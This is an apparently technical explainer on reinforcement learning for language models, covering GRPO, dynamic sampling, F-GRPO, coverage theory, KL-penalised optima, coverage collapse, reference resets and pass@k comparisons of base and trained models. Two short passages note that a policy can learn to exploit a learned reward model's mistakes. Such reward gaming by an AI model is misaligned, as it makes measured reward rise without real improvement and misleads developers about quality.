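*DAPO* tested dynamic sampling on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary GRPO took the model to 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four other changes brought it to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling brought it to 50%, the largest gain from any one change. The order of the changes affects these gains, because each change builds on the ones before it. The extra sampling did not lengthen training much, because the slowest responses already determined how long each step took and the model needed fewer steps.

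Dynamic sampling does not recover successes that the model failed to sample. When a hard prompt produces no successes, the system replaces it with a different prompt instead of trying it again. A prompt with a 1% success rate passes the filter 15% of the time, while one with a 50% success rate almost always passes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. It does, but ordinary GRPO has the same bias, because groups whose responses all receive the same reward contribute no learning signal there either. Dynamic sampling replaces those groups in the batch and leaves the balance between prompts much the same.

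Once a success does appear, GRPO gives it a lot of weight. With one correct answer in 16, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the whole update for a prompt is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

multiplied by the difference between the average gradient directions of the correct and incorrect responses. Here k is the number of correct responses and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One success in 16 gives a σ of 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5 for an evenly split group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies these rare successes further, but it still has to wait for dynamic sampling to find one.

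### Missing a rare correct answer among common ones

A group with both right and wrong answers can also miss a rare correct method. Suppose the policy solves a problem by a common method 49% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Most groups will contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO will update the policy on them, but few will contain the rare method.

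Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how likely this is. If μ is the total probability of a correct response and τ is the probability of the rare correct kind, a group of N is mixed but misses the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance of sampling no responses of the rare kind. The other two terms remove the silent groups, in which the responses are either all correct by the common method or all wrong.

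The chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare method rises and then falls as groups get larger, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method. The table shows this chance for the example above, alongside Qwen2.5-7B's average results on six maths benchmarks after Plyusov and colleagues trained it with different group sizes.

| Group size | Mixed but misses the rare method (example) | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@256 |
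|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight, which is also where the chance of a miss is highest in the example. The exact match is a coincidence that depends on the probabilities chosen for the example, and Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the results and the example have the same general shape.

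Repeatedly missing the rare method makes it even less likely to be sampled. In the simple model with one logit per response, suppose training raises the common method's logit by 2 and lowers that of the wrong answers by 2, without ever sampling the rare method. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to 98%, while the probability of the rare method falls from 1% to 0.27%. This does no harm on a problem that the common method solves, but it matters if the policy also becomes less likely to use the rare method on another problem where nothing else works.

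F-GRPO's correction multiplies each group's advantages by

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where k is the number of correct responses, and γ is a setting that was usually 0.5 in the experiments. A group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one gets 0.94. Training then pushes less hard on problems that the policy mostly solves. The correction doesn't detect a missing method or make the policy sample it.

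For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the correction raised average maths pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Pass@256 rose by 0.3 to 8.1 points in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three models. One of the algorithms was a version of DAPO without dynamic sampling. The base model's pass@256 was 70.5 before training, so for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO the correction prevented a loss in pass@256 but did not raise it above the base model's level.

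Much of the benefit in maths may come from making smaller updates overall. When Plyusov and colleagues kept ordinary GRPO but lowered the learning rate to match, pass@256 rose by 5.1 points to 69.2, compared with a gain of 6.2 points from F-GRPO. F-GRPO's weighting mattered more on tests of instruction following, logic and science, where ordinary GRPO scored 55.9, GRPO with the lower learning rate scored 57.9 and F-GRPO scored 63.3.

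A further experiment used mazes with only one correct path each. Pass@k still fell during training with ordinary GRPO, although there was no second correct path to miss. F-GRPO reduced this drop, so its weighting must do something besides protecting rare ways of solving a prompt. It probably also stops easy prompts from dominating updates to the shared parameters.

Training can also reduce the probability of rare choices that the policy does sample. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually suppresses low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

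### Why larger groups are not enough

Larger groups make a miss less likely, but even a perfect average over every possible response gives a rare one little influence. In the simple model, the exact gradient of the average reward on the logit of response z is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_z} = \pi(z)\,\bigl(r(z) - V\bigr)$$

where V is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Take the four-response toy again, in which V is 0.27. The mediocre response B has a probability of 0.25 and a reward of 0.4, so its gradient is 0.032. D, the best response, has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 1, so its gradient is 0.00007. Training would push about 450 times harder on B's logit than on D's, even though nothing had been missed.

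Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general form of this result for real language models, with any reward between −1 and 1:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

L is the length of the response, and γ here measures how much the logits change when the parameters change. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. If nearly all of those responses get about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use rewards.

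They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven contained many prompts on which the rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little to raise them. A higher learning rate, a different temperature and an entropy bonus weren't enough to fix this. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the experiments can't show how common the problem is today, because these models are tiny by current standards and had no chain of reasoning to vary.

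*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two responses correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

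To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, another small model, against several reward models and used a separate, high-quality reward model to stand in for human judgment. One of the reward models ranked every pair as the stand-in did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models whose scores were further apart. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on responses from other models had a correlation of −0.51. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

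A wide spread of scores does not make up for an inaccurate reward model. Over longer training, the gains from less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy learned to exploit the models' mistakes.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that gives D a very high score and every other response the same low score works very well for training a policy that often produces D, but is nearly useless for one that almost never does. The paper also shows that, in the simple model with exact gradients, a suitable reward model can guarantee fast learning, but the guaranteed time limit is inversely proportional to the good response's starting probability, which gives a factor of 10,000 for a response like D.

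## How the base model's coverage limits learning, and how coverage changes during training

A low starting probability slows learning, but the best policy under the training objective may still often give a response that the base model rarely samples. With a KL penalty, that policy has an exact formula. If the penalty is small enough, the policy gives a correct answer almost every time, even when the base model gives one only once in a million draws.

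### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

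The denominator gives every response a weight, but the weights don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. Under this best policy, each response's probability is therefore its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

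Online DPO has the same target. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that if the judge's choices follow the usual formula linking reward differences to preferences, learning those preferences exactly is equivalent to learning π\*.

If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the effect when the base model answers correctly once in a million draws.

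| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of a correct answer at the optimum | Gain in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.31 |

The change is abrupt because β appears in an exponential. A correct answer becomes more likely than not once β falls below about 0.072. With no penalty, the optimum gives only correct answers, however rare they were under the base model.

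β determines how large an improvement the objective permits, but it doesn't make the correct answer easier to find. How much sampling that takes depends on the base model's probabilities. If the base model answers a prompt correctly one time in a million, even a DAPO-sized batch of 8,192 responses, all to that prompt, would have less than a 1% chance of including a correct answer. Training may therefore never begin to raise that probability, even when the objective permits it to rise to nearly 100%.

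### Response coverage and Best-of-N

Huang and colleagues measure that sampling cost with a quantity called response coverage. For a policy π, it is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest possible reward for prompt x. If those responses have a total probability of 1/50, it takes 50 draws on average to see one, and response coverage averages this number over the prompts. Good coverage is therefore a low number. In the four-response toy, where the best response had a probability of 0.0001, the base model's coverage is 10,000.

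A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If a policy solves 99 of every 100 prompts half the time, but solves the other only once in a million draws, its coverage is about 10,000, which doesn't reflect how it does on a typical prompt. The definition also works better with a pass-or-fail grader, where every correct response counts as a best one, than with a reward model, which may give every response a slightly different score. Then only the top-scoring response counts, even if many others are nearly as good. Huang and colleagues address this by extending their main theorem to compare the trained policy with any chosen policy, not just the best possible one.

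Coverage directly determines the cost of Best-of-N sampling, a way of getting better answers without training. The developer draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. For a prompt on which the base model gives a best response with probability p, the chance of missing it is again (1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(pN). Averaging over prompts gives

$$\text{chance of a miss} \le \frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{N}$$

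so drawing 20 times the base model's coverage is enough to keep misses below 5%.

For a single prompt, the bound overstates the number of draws needed. The toy example needs about 30,000 draws, not 200,000, to have a 95% chance of including the best response. A mixture of prompts can come closer to the bound. Suppose the base model always succeeds on 90% of prompts and succeeds once in 1,000 draws on the rest. Its coverage is about 101, and with 1,000 draws per prompt it still fails to produce a success 3.7% of the time, compared with the bound's limit of 10%. In both cases the number of draws needed grows in proportion to coverage.

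Best-of-N also gives a standard for judging training algorithms. If plain sampling can find the best responses with computation proportional to coverage, training should not need vastly more. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it reaches a near-optimal policy using a number of sampled responses and gradient steps polynomial in the base model's coverage, the complexity of the policy family and the required accuracy.

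### A lower bound on sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that no algorithm in a broad class can avoid this limit on every problem. They use a slightly different measure, the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all responses, of the best policy's probability to the reference probability. If the best policy nearly always gives one response, the coefficient is about one divided by that response's reference probability, which matches response coverage for that prompt.

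Their proof concerns linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle / \beta\right)$$

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights that training adjusts. This resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The algorithm can sample a response, along with its features, from any policy in the family, not just the current one. It can also request rewards. It has no other information about the features or the reference model.

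With rewards and weights scaled to a range of about 1, an algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy on every such problem has two options. It can request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text. Otherwise the number of samples it draws must be at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^* \right\}$$

where C\* is the largest coverage coefficient that the problems may have.

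The hard case behind this result has one prompt and one hidden, high-reward response that the reference model rarely gives. The algorithm can tilt the policy in any direction by choosing θ, but the hidden response stays rare unless θ points in almost exactly the right direction. When d is large, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the right one, so the number of attempts needed to search through them grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to sample from the reference model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C\* draws.

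The middle term in the bound comes from the KL penalty. The best policy can't multiply a probability by more than exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards, so the coverage coefficient can't exceed that either. In the one-in-a-million example with β at 0.1, the coefficient is about 22,000 rather than a million, and a policy that never finds the correct answer falls only 0.002 short of the best objective value. The bound is therefore weak when the penalty is strong, because exp(1/(2β)) is only 148 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02 that term is 72 billion, and with enough features the coverage coefficient becomes the limiting term.

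This is a worst-case result, because the hidden response has almost nothing useful in common with the responses that the algorithm can easily sample, and there are no easier prompts to learn from. Real training often has both kinds of help. The framework also leaves out demonstrations, which would reveal the hidden response at once. However, a similar difficulty arises when models write one token at a time, rather than choosing a whole response at once. Huang and colleagues cite a related bound by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) for simplified models of this kind, in which the difficulty depends on how likely the base model is to answer correctly.

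An algorithm may need very different numbers of samples and rewards. Foster and colleagues note that algorithms that seek out uncertain responses can need far fewer rewards, even when coverage is poor. Ordinary online DPO doesn't seek out uncertain responses, and it scores both responses in every pair it samples, so in the worst case poor coverage increases the number of rewards it needs as much as the number of samples. Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm can need much less sampling if it can return to a partial response and explore from there. This requires a further assumption about the best policy, but the amount of sampling then depends on coverage at each token rather than over the whole response, which can greatly reduce the sampling needed for long responses.

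### Why offline DPO needs stronger coverage

Coverage also determines how well feedback on one set of responses carries over to another. Song and colleagues compare offline DPO with the standard PPO recipe. Both start from the same preference pairs, which the reference model generated.

Suppose PPO's reward model, trained on those pairs, has a small average error on the reference model's responses. If the policy gives no response more than C times as often as the reference model does, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most C times larger. A guarantee therefore needs some limit on C, and Song and colleagues consider two:

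- Global coverage requires one limit to hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference model's rarest response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens, so the limit would have to be at least 10^500.
- Local coverage requires the limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

They prove that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This is because DPO's loss does not directly limit a bad response missing from the dataset, so a policy can fit the data well and still give that response often. PPO samples from the policy as it trains, so if the policy starts giving a response that the reference model almost never gives, that response will be sampled and the KL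 penalty will rise.

Local coverage can be a demanding condition. A policy can raise a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, a factor of 100,000, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 1.1. Song and colleagues recognise that this factor can grow exponentially, but assume that it is reasonably small.

They also turned the theory into a method called HyPO, which trains with DPO on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty calculated from the policy's own unlabelled responses. On a text summarisation task, HyPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. This suggests that online methods benefit partly from using the policy's own responses, even without new labels.

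In their comparison of PPO and DPO, Song and colleagues define the online method as the policy that maximises the penalised objective, and they don't count the samples needed to find that policy. PPO can therefore need less coverage from its preference data than DPO does and still never sample an answer with a one-in-a-million probability.

### How coverage can improve from round to round

The base model's coverage describes only the start of training, since coverage changes as the policy does.

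Kim and colleagues analyse this for online DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a large batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and the next policy is the one that minimises the DPO loss on that batch. They measure coverage by how much the responses vary. If the target policy's responses differ in some feature but the current policy's are almost all alike in it, comparing the current policy's responses reveals little about how much that feature matters. The coverage measure reflects the worst such shortfall in variation. It equals 1 when the current policy matches the target, and its worst possible value rises as the policy gets further from the target.

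This can start a virtuous circle. A large enough first batch produces a policy closer to the target than the base model was. Being closer guarantees better coverage, so a second batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Kim and colleagues find that online DPO needs about C ln(1/ε) labelled pairs to reach an error of ε, where C is the worst coverage of any policy within the allowed distance of the target. They also prove that a method restricted to pairs from the base model needs about C/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the multiples of C are 4.6 and 10,000. (Each round fits the policy to one batch of noisy labels, so the batches must also be large enough to average out the noise if the error is to become very small.)

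Better coverage reduces the number of pairs needed in later rounds, but the first batch still has to contain about C pairs, the initial requirement that Foster and colleagues identified. C can be very large, since the general upper limit on it is exp(2R), where R bounds the distance between the base model's weights and the target's. The target's weights are the reward's weights divided by β, so halving β doubles that distance. If the target is far from the base model, the first batch may have to be too large to be practical.

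The proof also assumes that the labels follow the preference formula, that the family of policies contains the target, and that the target's responses vary in every feature, which rules out a target that always gives the same answer. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, Kim and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round. These results fit their theory, but don't by themselves show that better coverage caused the gains.

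### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can also get much worse during training, even while the average reward rises. Their result is for REINFORCE, the forerunner of PPO and GRPO. They use exact gradients, so sampling noise can't be the cause, and they give every response its own logit, so updates to one response can't interfere with another through shared parameters.

Their example has one prompt, a best response, a runner-up with a slightly lower reward, and many worthless responses. They also ran a version with 102 responses and a wider gap between the top two rewards, which makes the effect easier to see. The table shows the first step of that version, calculated from the exact gradient, probability × (reward − average reward), with a learning rate of 1.

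| Response | Reward | Base probability | Gradient on its logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 6.25% | 0.042 | 6.16% |
| Runner-up | 0.8 | 33.3% | 0.157 | 36.9% |
| 100 worthless responses (combined) | 0 | 60.4% | −0.002 each | 57.0% |

The average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.36, but the best response becomes less likely. Although its reward is higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up is more than five times as common, so the runner-up's logit rises almost four times as fast. As the worthless responses disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8. Only the best response is then well above average, but it has become so rare that its gradient is tiny, and the average reward stops improving for a long time.

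In this run, REINFORCE with a KL penalty to the base model took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Drawing 47 responses from the base model and keeping the best would have found the best response 95% of the time.

The KL penalty discourages responses from becoming rarer than they were in the base model. In effect, it adds β times the log of (base probability ÷ current probability) to each response's reward. The run used a β of 0.042, so a response that has become 100 times rarer gets a bonus of about 0.2. But the gradient is also scaled by the response's current probability, which is now 100 times smaller. The bonus grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer, so it doesn't make up for the smaller probability. A stronger penalty would counteract the decline sooner, but its optimum would be too close to the base model to reach the desired reward.

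The general theorem covers any fixed learning rate up to 0.2 and any strength of penalty. To get within ε of the best possible average reward and stay there, the policy must pass through a point where its coverage is worse than

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

even though the base model's coverage in this example is only 6. The number of steps needed also grows exponentially. For an ε of 0.0001, coverage gets worse than 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps.

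The delay of billions of steps has little effect on reward in that example, because the runner-up has a reward of 0.9997 and a policy that always gave it would lose only 0.0003 of the possible reward. In the run with 102 responses, the gap was larger, at 0.2, but the delay was only thousands of steps. The theorem shows that reward can rise while the policy loses its best responses. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models, or how much reward they lose as a result.

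PPO subtracts its critic's estimate of the average reward, but this doesn't shorten the plateau under exact gradients because it leaves them unchanged. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes its steps larger when rewards barely vary. The theorem doesn't cover this division, which might shorten the plateau if the gradients were exact. With sampled responses, it can't help when the best response never appears in a group.

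### How improvement and collapse fit together

Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose online DPO also keeps the base model as its reference throughout.

The answer lies partly in how far the optimiser goes on each batch. A squared-loss form of online DPO fits differences in log probability ratios to differences in reward:

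$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} - \bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

When a batch is sampled, the policy still equals π_t, and the gradient of this loss is exactly −4β times the gradient of REINFORCE with a KL penalty. If training takes only one small step on each batch, the two methods therefore follow the same path, including any collapse. Kim and colleagues instead minimise the loss fully in each round, which lets the policy jump close to the target without passing through the bad region.

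They also require a batch large enough for the worst policy within the allowed distance of the target. In Huang and colleagues' example, some policies within that distance almost never give the best response, so the batch could have to be enormous. The two results therefore apply under different conditions. Coverage improves when each round has enough data and the optimiser uses it fully, but many small steps towards a distant target can make coverage much worse on the way.

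### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. Each round then uses a strong penalty that keeps the policy close to where the round began. If the optimiser solves every round exactly, the formula for the optimum applies repeatedly, and after t rounds the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)/\beta}$$

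In the run with 102 responses, the version with resets used a β of 1.28, about 30 times as strong as the fixed penalty. The table applies the formula to that case.

| Rounds completed | Best response | Runner-up | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

With a fixed reference and the same strong penalty, the policy could never get past the row for one round. With resets, the improvements accumulate, and the best response becomes more likely each round. Thirty rounds at a β of 1.28 lead to the same policy as one round at a thirtieth of that value, or 0.043. This is almost exactly the fixed penalty that REINFORCE used, so both methods were moving toward nearly the same policy, and resets avoided the collapse by taking a different path toward it.

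The measured run matches this calculation. With 100 gradient steps per round, training with resets reached an average reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in its thirtieth round. With 10 steps per round, it took 520 steps, compared with 7,364 for REINFORCE.

Strong regularisation helps because a response's gradient depends on its current probability. If the policy stays close to the latest reference during a round, a good response can't become much rarer before the round ends. The round's target is also close to that reference and makes the best responses more likely. The main theorem shows that if every round ends close enough to its target, then for most prompts the policy's probability of giving a best response never falls below half the base model's.

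Resets only preserve the coverage a model already has. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer once in a million samples. With β at 1, each round of exact updates would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, so 14 rounds would make one more likely than not. But actual training relies on samples, and in the first round a million samples contain one correct answer on average.

The proofs cover simplified versions of several algorithms. The table gives the main terms in their upper bounds on sampling and optimisation, where C is the base model's response coverage and ε is the permitted shortfall in average reward. It omits logarithms and factors that depend on the features and the size of the rewards.

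| Algorithm | Method in each round | Sampled responses | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Maximises penalised reward on a reused batch | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | Adds PPO's clipping | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |
| KimiPO | Fits log ratios to rewards minus their mean | C^1.25/ε^3.5 | C^1.25/ε^3.5 |
| KimiPO-Norm | Uses a more accurate baseline from extra samples | C^1.5/ε⁴ | C/ε³ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences between two responses | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |

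The squared-loss methods in the last three rows compare the new policy with the current one, so the reset is built into the loss. KimiPO closely follows the algorithm behind the Kimi models. PPO-Lite's bound on samples also holds for more general policies if an optimiser can solve each round accurately enough. But its bound on gradient steps holds only for linear softmax policies.

PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite stand in for both PPO and GRPO. They use the rewards directly, without a critic or GRPO's comparison within a group, and both need the KL penalty. Clipping limits the influence of large probability ratios on the batch, but Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

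### From simplified policies to language models

Some training recipes already reset the reference periodically. Huang and colleagues cite those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training. ProRL's developers used resets because the penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. The theory describes this problem for a strong fixed penalty, but the problem doesn't show that coverage was collapsing.

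Other recipes are further from the theory. Huang and colleagues report that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch and either drop the penalty or keep it fixed to one reference. The main theorem assumes that each round brings the policy much closer to its exact target. With a base coverage of 16 and 30 rounds, the KL divergence between each policy and its target could be no more than about 0.00000025. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the small run did best with only 10 steps per round. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding which settings to combine, such as a stronger penalty with tighter clipping, than for choosing their exact values.

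The guarantees for complete training runs also assume fixed features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them, but a real network's features change as it learns. The proofs treat each response as a single choice, although small changes at each token can multiply into a very large change over a long response. They also don't cover tasks in which a model acts, observes the result and acts again.

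A drawback of resetting the reference is that the policy can drift further from the base model in every round. The average reward can keep rising because the policy is exploiting a learned reward model's mistakes. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is correct.

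## What repeated sampling shows about models before and after training

The theory allows that training could make rare correct answers easier to sample, or that it could make a model more reliable while its rarer solutions disappear. Researchers look for both outcomes by drawing many responses from a model before and after training and plotting pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves, against k.

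Suppose a base model is tried on 100 problems. It solves 60 of them in 30% of attempts, another 30 in 1% of attempts, and the last 10 in about one attempt in a million. Now suppose two training runs each raise its success rate on the 60 easiest problems to 70%. In run A, the rate on the next 30 falls to 0.2%. Run B keeps that rate at 1% and also raises the rate on the last 10 to 1%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
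|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 18% | 64% | 88% | 90% |
| After run A | 42% | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| After run B | 42% | 66% | 97% | 100% |

The two runs look the same at k = 1. At larger k, run A's curve drops below the base model's, while run B's stays above it. Run A is an example of sharpening, in which training increases the frequency of solutions the base model already produces, here at the expense of rarer ones.

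When the base model's pass@k curve crosses above the trained model's, the trained model solves fewer problems in total at that k, but it may still solve a few that the base model doesn't. A trained model that is still ahead at k = 1,024 may only be more likely to produce answers that the base model would produce once in 10,000 attempts.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison across many models. For maths, they used pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models, the latter with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. They tested these on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME, and drew 128 responses per problem on the easier sets and 1,024 on the AIME. They also tested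 code-writing models and a model that reasons about images, which had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

The trained models led at k = 1, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Models trained with DAPO and another strong recipe started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME, but they also fell behind as k increased.

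After training, the models solved almost no problems that they hadn't solved before. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of about 50 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after. It failed on four problems it had previously solved and solved one new one.

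Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, using 2,000 competition problems, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++ are policy-gradient methods that, like GRPO, do not use a critic. The table gives percentages for 821 held-out competition problems and for MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Model | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
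|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The algorithms' results differ little. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 on the held-out problems is still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues regard this gap as improvement that training failed to capture. But the results in the table are more favorable to reinforcement learning than their main result is. At k = 256, three of the six trained models match or slightly exceed the base model on the held-out problems, and all six slightly exceed it on MATH500. Training more than doubled pass@1 with almost no loss of coverage.

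The GRPO figures in the table match those for step 150 of a longer run. With further training to step 450, held-out pass@1 rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of eight gave a higher pass@128, although that run was shorter, which would also have raised it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which counts somewhat against the idea that a penalty towards the base model protects rare solutions.

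### Would the base model have written these responses?

To see whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the base model found it, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less predictable text. The base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's responses as on the base model's own most predictable responses. The paper concludes that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning.

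The check used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can barely raise it. A 1,000-token response in which every token has probability 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05. If four of those tokens instead had probability 0.001, the response would be nearly a trillion times less likely, but its perplexity would rise only to 1.08. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of the tokens high probability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would ever generate the whole response.

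Distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the base model would not have sampled.

### Counting the problems gained and lost

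A pass@k curve shows only totals, so Wu and colleagues compared results problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*. They drew thousands of responses per problem for most of the models in the table, and 256 for OLMo-2.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
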